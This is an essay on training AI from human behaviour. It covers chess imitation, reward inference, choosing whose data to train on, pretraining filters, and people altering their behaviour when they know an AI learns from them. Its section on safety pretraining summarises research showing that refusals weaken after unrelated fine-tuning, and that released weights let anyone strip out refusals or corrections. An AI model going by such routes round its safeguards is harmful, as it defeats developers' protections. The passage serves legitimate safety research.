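
McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted a chess program that makes the mistakes people make, which could be useful for teaching. They trained nine versions of a model called Maia, each on 12 million games between players in one band of ratings, from the 1100s to the 1900s. They tested how often each version predicted the move a person played.

Each version was best at predicting the moves of players at or near the level it had learned from, and got about 51 to 53 per cent of them right. Weakening Stockfish, a strong program, by limiting how many moves ahead it looked did not have this effect. The weakened versions matched 33 to 41 per cent of human moves, and they matched strong players better than weak ones. Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself, matched at most 46 per cent.

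Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Given the position, the players' ratings, the time left and other information, the network was right 71.7 per cent of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders. So people's mistakes are partly predictable. A vote can still correct predictable mistakes if a position confuses everyone but leads them to different bad moves, because the good move can still be the most popular.

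Maia, like the models in *Transcendence*, plays the move it gives the highest probability, but its developers judge it differently, by how well it matches human moves. If most players rated 1100 fall into a trap, Maia succeeds by falling into it too. According to the voting account, it should repeat the mistakes that are common at its level and omit the rare ones, and so play somewhat better than the people it learned from. To reproduce the rare mistakes too, a developer would have to choose moves at random according to Maia's probabilities.

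Maia failed to predict nearly half of people's moves. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25 per cent improvement in prediction over Maia. If that result holds up, some of the moves that looked random followed regular patterns that Maia had missed.

The common argument therefore holds for shared mistakes but not for scattered ones. Choosing the most likely action can even make a shared mistake more frequent, as it did at the stop sign. A larger network doesn't solve the problem either, as with the annotators' errors in ImageNet.

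### From the act to the aim

A vote can only choose among things that people do. To improve on the most popular action, a program needs information about what people are trying to achieve. The rules of chess define the aim, but for most behaviour someone has to infer it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a developer looks for a reward that would explain people's behaviour, then has a program maximise that reward.

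Since people err, the developer also needs a model of how their actions depend on what they want. The usual choice is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × R(action))

where R is the reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the worst. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from the idea that people settle for something good enough. Of all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a given average amount, this one has the most randomness, so it builds in no further assumptions about how the person chooses.

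Suppose a commuter takes the main road on 80 mornings out of 100 and the back road on the other 20. Dividing one probability by the other gives

0.8 / 0.2 = exp(β × (R_main − R_back))

so β × (R_main − R_back) = ln 4, or about 1.39. (With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model that developers use for preference labels.) Her choices reveal only the product. A reliable chooser with a slight preference for the main road and an erratic one with a strong preference would leave the same record.

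Suppose the main road is ten minutes quicker and the developer assumes she cares only about time. Each minute saved is then worth 0.139, so every five minutes saved doubles the odds. A program that maximises this reward takes the main road every morning. If a bypass opens that saves another five minutes, the program takes the bypass, even though nobody in the records has ever driven on it. A program that infers an aim could in this way go beyond anything people did.

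But she may have had a good reason for taking the back road, such as dropping a child at school, in which case the program removes 20 sensible decisions as if they were mistakes. The formula also fails on consistent mistakes. Suppose she never uses a tunnel because she wrongly believes it still charges a toll. Since the model counts only rare choices as mistakes, it treats her avoidance as strong dislike of the tunnel, and a program that pursues the inferred reward will avoid it too.

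Such consistent mistakes are common. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list several that psychologists have documented, including misjudging very high and very low probabilities and choosing differently when the same options are worded differently. Inferring aims with the noisy-choice formula therefore has much the same weakness as voting, because it can correct random mistakes but treats consistent ones as preferences.

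### Pursuing a goal or avoiding its opposite

A developer might hope to infer how people go wrong along with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour cannot reveal both. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour depends on a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions.
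2. Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The planner could, for instance, ignore the reward and produce the same actions whatever it was. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
3. In particular, a person who perfectly pursues R does exactly what a person who perfectly avoids −R would do. More generally, if p and R explain her behaviour, so do their opposites.
4. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is right. One explanation turns into the other when two signs change, so the shortest computer programs that describe them are about equally long.
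5. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all, because they contain little beyond a description of the behaviour itself.
6. A sensible explanation also has to specify the person's biases, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones.
7. To reach a sensible explanation, an observer therefore needs assumptions about people that neither behaviour nor simplicity can supply.

A reward difference of 1.39 with β = 1 fits the commuter's record, but a difference of −1.39 with β = −1 fits it equally well. In the second case, she wants the route that keeps her on the road as long as possible but usually takes the quicker one by mistake. A program that relied on this explanation would take the back road every morning to help her.

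One of the absurd explanations in step 5 is that she has no wants and just follows a fixed list of actions. Another is that she always wanted to do exactly what she did, and so has never made a mistake. A program that pursued the reward implied by this second explanation would copy her exactly, which is behavioural cloning.

Recording more of a person's behaviour cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. The claim about sign changes holds only for a reasonable programming language, since somebody could devise one in which the sensible explanation has a one-letter name. Step 6 is a conjecture, which they support with examples. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include the size of each effect. Even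 without step 6, steps 3 and 4 leave the observer unable to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

People nevertheless judge one another's aims every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. I think they are right, and that their result is less discouraging than it first appears, because although a developer needs some assumptions about people, some fairly good ones are available.

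### Assumptions about people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption, resource rationality, which is that people make sensible use of their limited time, memory and attention. A commuter who takes her usual road without checking the traffic may be avoiding the effort of planning, so the program does not have to infer that she likes traffic queues. The program can also give more weight to decisions she thought about for longer. Under this assumption, she is unlikely to be skilfully working against her own goals.

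This approach starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and supplies what they said was missing. They had considered the idea themselves and judged it extremely difficult to apply. Someone still has to decide how much effort each kind of thinking takes, and a wrong figure could again make a mistake look like a preference.

Another approach is to combine several kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat many human acts as choices from a set of options. Someone who compares two routes for a robot chooses between two options, while someone who demonstrates a route has implicitly chosen it from all the possible ones. Even switching a robot off is a choice, since she could have let it carry on. If the acts are independent once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply:

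P(all the acts | R) = P(act 1 | R) × … × P(act n | R)

Say that a robot's owner may or may not mind it crossing a rug, with even odds at first. She walks round the rug herself, which has a probability of 0.5 if she minds and 0.2 if she doesn't. Later she switches the robot off as it heads for the rug, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Her walk raises the chance that she minds to 71 per cent, and switching the robot off raises it to 88 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

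Jeon and colleagues tried combining demonstrations and comparisons in simulated grid worlds. Demonstrations were most useful early on, when the program had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. But the simulated people always chose the option with the higher reward, so the experiments did not test how well the method works when people make mistakes. Jeon and colleagues also warn that if the program's model of people is wrong, it may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

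Multiplying probabilities does not by itself answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because exp(βR) stays the same when β and R both change sign. Even a thousand acts of different kinds would fit the opposite reward just as well. A developer must therefore assume that β is positive for at least one kind of act. She could assume, for example, that people who calmly say what they want are usually right about it. She can then check the other kinds of evidence against what people say, and perhaps discover a situation in which people reliably act against their own wishes.

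### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to inferring a reward and maximising it at all. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and may be incomplete. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are equal.

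They accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they propose standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on.

The objection concerns what counts as a mistake. A driver who rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction may be getting what she wants, which is to save a few seconds. A program that correctly inferred her aim would also roll through, perhaps more efficiently. It would be repeating her mistake if judged by traffic law, or by what nearly all the drivers in the invented survey said a car should do. The same difficulty arises on social media, where what people engage with differs from what they say they want to see.

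Agreed standards would not free a model from human error either. People have to write them, and a model that learns to apply them will probably learn from people's judgements, which can depend on how a developer words the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that even a formal theory of moral reasoning would ultimately have to be checked against human judgements. Their proposal better explains why the car should stop than the driver's preferences do, but it leaves much of the work of finding and correcting shared mistakes to the people who negotiate the standards.

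### Training on results that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so later training need not depend on what people did or wanted. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 12 million games are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. Each version of Maia has the same general kind of network and learned from the same number of games, but people had played those games, and Maia became good at predicting people's moves. Language models can now learn from checkable results too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers and a required layout. At that stage, it had no human-written solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during this training. A majority vote among 64 of the model's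 own answers to each problem raised the figure to 86.7 per cent, so some of its remaining mistakes also varied from one attempt to the next. The model had started from text largely written by people, but an error common in that text earned no reward if it led to a wrong answer. No program can check in this way whether a comment is offensive, so a model that learns to judge comments still depends on people's verdicts and can learn any mistakes they share.

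## Choosing whose behaviour a model learns from

Where no program can check whether an answer is right, a developer can still choose whose answers the model learns from. Developers of software that reads X-rays, for example, have specialists label the images. Hagendorff proposes extending this practice to behavioural traces, so that a car learns only from good drivers and a social network's ranking system learns only from thoughtful users.

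### The case for a chosen subgroup

The argument runs as follows:

1. A trained model reflects the behaviour in its training data.
2. People differ in how well they behave at a given task, and these differences go along with education, personality and social background.
3. Digital traces reveal who behaves well, since programs can already infer age, income, mood and personality from clicks, typing and phone sensors.
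4. Developers should therefore train a model on the people who are most competent or morally mature at the task, and not on everybody.

Hagendorff describes choosing whose behaviour a model learns from as a move from using everyone's data (n = all) to using data from only part of the population (n = X). The loss of data seems tolerable to him because developers can compensate for small data sets, for example by starting from a model that has already learned a related task.

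For cars, he begins with accident research. People who cause crashes are more likely to be young, male, aggressive and impulsive, and to have low incomes, poor mental health or little driving experience. A program could infer many of these traits, and the car could also measure pedal pressure, following distance, head movements, loudspeaker volume and the driver's outbursts. The developer would then drop or downgrade the records of drivers who seem risky. The preferred drivers are experienced and calm, react quickly and "tend to be female".

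For social media, Hagendorff distinguishes fast, impulsive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. He proposes that a platform measure how quickly people comment and scroll, and train its ranking mostly on deliberate behaviour. It would also favour users who have more education and no extreme political or religious views. He reports, from a single source, that committees inside Facebook wanted to lower the scores of posts by very active users on the far left and far right, and that the company's leaders refused.

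Learning from deliberate behaviour may not have the expected effect. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, attacks on the other political side stayed about as common.

### Who decides, and who gets a profile

Hagendorff answers seven objections. Those about ranking people, paternalism and transparency question a developer's right to decide whose behaviour is good. He replies that ethics has always judged behaviour, that marketers already rank people for worse purposes, and that people mostly share the same moral intuitions, since hardly anyone wants a car that drives recklessly. He adds that a few engineers already make choices for millions of users without asking, so they may as well choose carefully. He wants developers to publish their criteria.

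These replies show that somebody has to choose, but not that it should be developers. Hagendorff partly concedes this by asking for a coalition that includes social scientists and ethicists, and for a broader one when the stakes are higher. The agreement he relies on is also much stronger for cars than for social media, where users disagree about which views are extreme.

The objections about privacy, accuracy and discrimination arise because the developer needs a profile of each person. Hagendorff responds to the privacy objection that the tracking already happens and that developers can anonymise the data, for instance by adding noise. But a program must infer that a driver is impulsive before anyone can remove her records, and anonymising the data afterwards doesn't undo that inference.

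He argues that a wrong profile rarely matters, because developers pool the data and only an overwhelming number of errors would skew the model. That is true of errors scattered at random. But if 5 per cent of drivers come from a community where people talk loudly in cars, and the program mistakes this for aggression, an error rate of 5 per cent is enough to remove the whole community from the training set.

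Hagendorff accepts that his selection discriminates, but defends selecting people by a feature that matters for the task. He gives the example of a fire service, which tends to prefer men because it needs people who can lift heavy weights. But a fire service that tests lifting will hire any woman who passes, so the example supports choosing people for what they can do, not choosing drivers by sex.

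The remaining objection is commercial. Hagendorff admits that while a safer car may sell better, a platform that shows less engaging posts loses advertising. He replies that profit does not justify harm. That gives companies a reason to accept the loss, but it is not evidence that they will, and Facebook's leaders apparently did not.

### Selecting drivers or selecting braking

Hagendorff's list of good signs mixes facts about drivers, such as sex and income, with facts about driving, such as keeping a proper distance. Which kind a developer selects by affects the quality and number of the training examples. Suppose women and men each make 500 approaches to a junction, and the women brake in good time on 425 and the men on 375. A developer who keeps only the women's records has 500 examples, 75 of which show late braking, while one who keeps every timely stop has 800 examples and no late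 braking.

Selecting the acts also avoids most of the problems with profiles. A program can work out whether a driver braked in time from the car's speed and its distance from the junction, without any information about the driver. It uses no audio, so it can't mistake a loud conversation for aggression.

In the published paper, Hagendorff says he would rank types of behaviour or personality traits rather than individuals. His preprint recommended the same wording for describing the ranking "in a more politically correct manner". Ranking a trait still ranks everyone who has it, so the wording makes little difference to an impulsive driver whose records the developer drops. Her good driving has the same chance of being included as anyone else's only if the developer selects records by what the driver did on each occasion.

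Some acts are hard to judge one at a time. A radiologist's mark on an X-ray is hard to check, so developers rely on her training and record. A driver who has gone twenty years without a crash may be doing something right that no single clip shows. Training and track records are still facts about how well someone does the task, and a developer can use them without asking about sex or income.

### Bias on purpose

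Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, turn the proposal into a defence of bias. They would add bias deliberately, so that a model reflects the world as it should be rather than as it is, whereas fairness researchers usually try to remove bias from data or correct a model's outputs. They argue that removing bias suggests a neutrality nobody can achieve, and that even neutrality is a political position.

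Their cases again include cars and social media. In another case, an online shop trains its recommendation model only on customers who care about health and the environment. The model would learn what those customers buy, which may be of little use to someone who buys very different things. Hagendorff notes elsewhere that sustainable products can cost more, so the model might also learn mainly from wealthier customers.

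The other half of the paper argues for building human rules of thumb into learning programs. This would help with the selection, because a developer who discards most people's records needs a program that can learn from less data. Rules of thumb ignore most of the available information, and sometimes predict better as a result. For example, relying on the most recent figures could beat Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu cases with 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries. Fabi and Hagendorff call their ideas tentative, and neither they nor Hagendorff writing alone test the selection in an experiment.

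### Whose writing passes for good

Hagendorff recommends text that publishers, reviewers or editors have checked, and expects worse from lay writers. Developers of language models have selected text for years, which provides a partial test of this advice. OpenAI applied a similar standard when it filtered training text for GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. The filter was a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on the forum site Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

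For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. The filter estimates the probability that an article is high quality. They averaged these probabilities for each school and used a regression on 968 schools to separate the influences of wealth, education and location.

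With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county. The score rose by about one point for every doubling of local house prices, and by about the same for every 17-point increase in the percentage of local adults with degrees. Each effect is small, and together the factors explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, but the effects add up for schools in urban areas with high house prices and many graduates.

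The filter's preference is harder to justify because its scores had little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored much the same. The scores for 12,100 essays from an English test correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The study measured only what passes the filter, not how a model trained on the resulting text behaves.

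The filter scored texts without any information about who wrote them and still favoured some writers over others, so selecting acts does not by itself prevent selecting people. The criterion also has to measure something that matters for the task. Braking in good time is obviously connected to safety, but a text's resemblance to Wikipedia is much more loosely connected to whether it is worth learning from. The filter's description was public, but someone still had to run the filter on real writing to find out whom it favoured.

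### Using everything is also a selection

Even if a developer doesn't filter the posts, the model will learn more from people who post more, because each post counts equally, as in the example of the lawyer and the myth about contract law. Suppose 10 people post 90 times each and another 90 people post once each. The 10 active people supply 900 of the 990 posts, or 91 per cent of the training set.

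Real collections are at least as uneven. In OpenWebText, a public copy of the collection of web pages popular on Reddit, Gururangan and colleagues found that one per cent of the 311,000 websites supplied 75 per cent of the documents.

A developer can divide each record's weight by the number of records its author left, so that every author counts equally. The 10 active people then make up 10 per cent of the total, but a quiet person's single post, perhaps a careless one, counts as much as all the posts of someone who wrote 90. People who posted nothing still have no influence. The developer has to choose one of these arrangements.

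### Removing harmful text

Filters for harmful text come closest to what Hagendorff wants, because they remove text for the conduct it shows rather than for how well it is written. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from certain web addresses or pages with swear words. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader approach, in which the developers removed sexual material and sensitive personal details from the pretraining text and later gave the model separate safety training.

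Simple filtering rules often remove text that should be kept. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A list of slurs flagged a slightly higher share of the sentences mentioning people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged. That figure may be too high for web text in general, because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters disagreed.

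A more accurate filter does not guarantee a safer model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 using classifiers, one of them trained on 10,000 labelled examples. They then pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of this text. All the models received the same later training, which included refusing harmful requests, and nearly always refused them afterwards. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety but can weaken refusals, and counted how often each model complied with harmful requests.

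| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Adding moral lessons based on the same harmful text | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. The improvement came from text that reframed harmful content. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching was rewritten as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the picture is so sad. The table does not show how much the moral lessons would achieve alone, because each step builds on the one before.

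The researchers lowered the rate further, to about 8 per cent, by marking harmful passages instead of removing them. They scattered a special warning token through each passage during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a program looks one token ahead and discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the warning. The model needs examples of harmful text to learn when the warning applies.

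Language models wrote the new conversations, refusals and lessons, so this method replaces human behaviour more than it selects from it. Tice and colleagues also found that adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices more than filtering did. They report only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities.

Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge or skills. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the pretraining text, using medicine as a harmless test case. Filtering became more effective as models grew. At the largest size, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Unlike Maini and colleagues, Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models could still learn to respond properly to medical questions.

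Filtering knowledge out of the training data matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model and undo its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes experiments on models with 6.9 billion weights, in which the strongest filter removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. It reports that the models resisted tampering best when the researchers combined filtering with safeguards added after pretraining.

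Filtering out unsafe examples does not guarantee that a model's output will be safe. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators that produced unsafe pictures although their training set contained no images labelled unsafe. When the training images were real photographs instead of synthetic ones, 23.1 per cent of outputs were unsafe. The models probably assembled unsafe pictures from elements that were each harmless. Further training on only safe images made the models less safe, so a developer who selects good examples at one stage can't count on the benefit lasting.

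Filtering also reduces the amount of training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines training with plenty of computing power but little text, and questions whether developers in that position should filter for quality at all. Misleading text that looks just like good text could seriously harm a model, but the researchers did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. They focus on a model's ability, however, and a page that improves a model's grammar may also teach it insults.

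### Toxic text that made correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether training a model on more insults might make it easier to stop it from producing them. They trained models with about a billion weights on cleaned web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They kept the amount of clean text the same so that having less of it could not explain any harm. They trained each version twice.

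The idea depends on how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activity, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept i by its largest absolute cosine with any other concept j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length one. If toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless one. With a cosine of 0.4, the side effect is half as large. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap fell as its share of the data grew.

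After the language models were trained with 4chan data, simple classifiers that read their internal activity identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average, but the classifiers became very accurate in more parts of the network. The researchers then corrected the models by shifting activity away from toxicity in the 30 parts where the classifiers were most accurate, while the models wrote.

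Without this correction, more 4chan text led to more toxic writing. With it, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan grew, then rose again, so the best corrected model had a moderate amount of abuse in its training text. Li and colleagues tested a share of 25 per cent to make sure they passed the best point, but they do not recommend going that high.

The models were small, and toxicity is probably easier to locate than dishonesty or bad advice. The study also relied on Perspective API to define toxicity, and the API's scores may partly reflect some raters' beliefs. Still, like Maini and colleagues, it found that a model trained only on clean text was harder to make safe than one that had also learned from harmful material in some form.

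*Deep Ignorance* reaches the opposite conclusion mainly because it assumes that someone else controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it each time it generates text, but someone who downloads the weights can switch the correction off and then has a model that is unusually good at abuse.

For drivers, these results suggest keeping some bad driving and marking it as bad. A model could learn

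P(action | situation, quality of driving)

from everyone's records, and the developer would ask it for good driving when it runs the car. The model would then learn what junctions look like from all the drivers, but how to behave at them mostly from the good ones. Nobody in these studies tried this on a road.

### Careful drivers and rare emergencies

Good drivers may seldom get into the situations where a model most needs examples, so even a fair and accurate selection of them can leave gaps in the training data. Selecting drivers by income would have a similar effect, since it would probably remove many recordings of the roads that poorer drivers use.

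Suppose a developer has a million clips from careful drivers and a million from everyone else. Careful drivers behave badly in 1 per cent of ordinary clips, compared with 10 per cent for the others, so they are the better source for ordinary driving. But careful drivers get into only 100 emergencies and handle 90 of them well, while the others get into 2,000 and handle 1,200 well.

Suppose that the trained car copies bad responses as often as they appear in its examples. Suppose also that having only n emergency clips to learn from adds a further failure rate of 5/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The car's total failure rate in emergencies is then

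share of bad responses + 5/√n

| Clips used for training | Emergency clips | Bad responses | Added by having few clips | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers only | 100 | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Everyone | 2,100 | 39% | 11% | 49% |
| Good responses, whoever made them | 1,290 | 0% | 14% | 14% |

The car that learned only from careful drivers copies fewer bad responses but fails more often in emergencies, because its training examples include so few of them. Selecting good responses from all drivers works far better than either alternative, and 1,200 of the 1,290 examples selected this way come from people Hagendorff's method would exclude.

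The careful car may still be safer overall than the car that learned from everyone. If it drives like the people it learned from, it gets into about 100 emergencies per million clips and fails in 60 of them, while the other car gets into about 1,050 and fails in about 520. But in emergencies that a car doesn't cause, such as a child running into the road, the careful car is more dangerous because it lacks examples to learn from.

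Developers can select good responses only if they can recognise them. A driver who swerves and misses a child may have reacted well or just been lucky, and one who brakes perfectly on ice may still hit something. If developers judge by outcomes, the training set will include some lucky swerves and leave out some good braking.

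## When people change their behaviour because a machine learns from it

Selecting good driving for a training set works best if drivers don't know about it. Once they hear that a company trains its cars on timely braking, some may brake earlier to set a good example, and others may do so only when they are on camera. Training methods mostly treat behaviour as fixed before training starts. That assumption fails when people act differently because they know a machine is learning from them, when a model's output changes what they do next, or when they hand their task to another model, whose work is then mistaken for theirs.

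### Teaching an AI to bargain

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, they split it that way, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30 per cent.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people accept or reject 24 proposals for splitting $10 that offered them $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3), but the two groups responded to fair offers in about the same way.

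The participants might have rejected unfair offers so that the AI would later make them better ones. To test this, the researchers told one group in a second experiment that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than people who were told nothing about training, and about as many as people who expected to face the AI themselves. Estimates from the test statistics suggest that training increased rejection of unfair offers by roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

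Teaching fairness cost participants little, however. The bonus was 5 per cent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. People accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher, so the effect may shrink when teaching costs more.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five such experiments and finds that the change lasted. Participants who had trained an AI in the first session still rejected more unfair offers when they came back, even though the researchers told them that nobody would use their new choices for training. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the sessions were two or three days apart, and the effect did not depend on a webcam icon that had reminded people of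 the training. The researchers call the lasting change a habit, but the first session took only about five minutes, and people may instead have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers.

The motive is also unclear. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), a follow-up by Treiman, Ho and Kool, supports this. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Accepting low offers would have taught the AI to do the same and earned participants more in both sessions, but they still rejected unfair offers.

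Whether a rejection teaches an AI to make fairer offers depends on how the AI learns, which the researchers did not specify in the 2023 experiments. Suppose the AI makes whichever offer earns it the most money on average. In an invented example with $10 to split, people accept $3 in 75 per cent of cases and $4 in 85 per cent. Offering $3 earns the AI an average of $7 × 0.75, or $5.25, and offering $4 earns it $6 × 0.85, or $5.10, so it offers $3. If people who know they are teaching the AI accept $3 only 60 per cent of the time, that offer earns $4.20 and the AI switches to $4.

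The teachers' choices would mislead a developer who wants to predict what people accept in ordinary life. They may be the better data for a developer who wants an AI that treats people fairly, just as drivers' answers about the stop sign were better data than their driving. Treiman says in the Government Technology article that people might drive especially carefully if they were training a car. In a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, she says, a car trained on such driving could be more dangerous.

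People can also teach a machine to behave badly. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### Swiping to steer a feed

Users of a video app can work out for themselves that it learns from their behaviour. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 people who used Chinese platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (where people share posts). To influence what they would see next, 20 ignored posts or swiped past them, almost as many as the 21 who used the "Not interested" button. Nineteen ran searches for the same reason, and 14 deliberately clicked on posts. One talked loudly about a subject so that the app would pick it up.

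Li and colleagues call this intentional implicit feedback. The platform records an ordinary swipe, but the user means it as an instruction, so it is partly a behavioural trace and partly an annotation. One user preferred swiping to pressing the "Not interested" button because she feared that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. When people wanted more variety, they mostly searched, swiped and clicked, whereas they used the buttons to get rid of offensive posts and advertisements.

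A deliberate swipe is easy to misread. Li and colleagues describe a student who skips videos she would normally enjoy because her feed has become repetitive. As an invented example, suppose that a viewer dislikes 30 per cent of the videos she sees and skips 90 per cent of those. She also skips 10 per cent of the videos she likes because she is busy. Dislike then accounts for 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79 per cent, of her skips. If she starts skipping another 20 per cent of the videos she likes for variety, the figure falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or 56 per cent. A model that still treats each skip as dislike will learn the wrong tastes.

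Steering could also make the data more informative. Li and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Haupt and colleagues in which users initially choose what to watch with later recommendations in mind, which lets the system tell their preferences apart. The interviews can't show which effect is larger, because they record what people believed about their feeds, and some of those beliefs were wrong. One woman searched for a new anime series to change her feed, but the app kept showing her merchandise from the old one.

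### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can change people's behaviour even when nobody is trying to teach it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

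An ordinary loss assumes that the records stay the same whichever model the developer chooses. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of records that arises when a model with weights θ is in use. Retraining on the latest records then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the records that result from its use produces the same model. "Performative Prediction" proves that repeated retraining converges on such a model if the loss is smooth and curved enough, and if a small change in the model changes the records only slightly.

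Their example of a biased coin shows that a stable model need not have the lowest loss. With invented numbers, let p be the predicted probability of an event and q the actual one, where

q = 0.7 + 0.2 × (p − 0.5)

so a higher prediction makes the event more likely. A model that starts at p = 0.5 sees the event 70 per cent of the time. Retraining moves p to 0.70, then 0.74, then 0.748, and it settles at 0.75, where prediction and outcome agree. The average squared error there is 0.188. But a model that predicts 0.83 has an average squared error of 0.183, even though the event then happens only 77 per cent of the time. Its forecast is wrong, but it pushes the event closer to certainty, which makes the event easier to predict. A developer who looks for the lowest loss in use may therefore choose a model that makes people more predictable.

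### A recommender that learns from its own display

Suppose a site shows each visitor either item A or item B, and currently shows A 60 per cent of the time. Visitors click each item 10 per cent of the times it is shown. Out of 1,000 showings, A gets 60 clicks and B gets 40, so A has the higher raw count although visitors like both equally.

A's share of showings now depends on how the site turns clicks into showings. If the site shows each item in proportion to its clicks, A stays at 60 per cent. A's share grows only if the site gives the leading item a larger share of showings than its share of clicks, for instance by showing items in proportion to the square of their clicks, which has the same effect as setting the temperature to 0.5. The table gives A's share of showings over four rounds of retraining, ignoring chance. In the last two rows, visitors prefer B and click it on 12 per cent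 of its showings.

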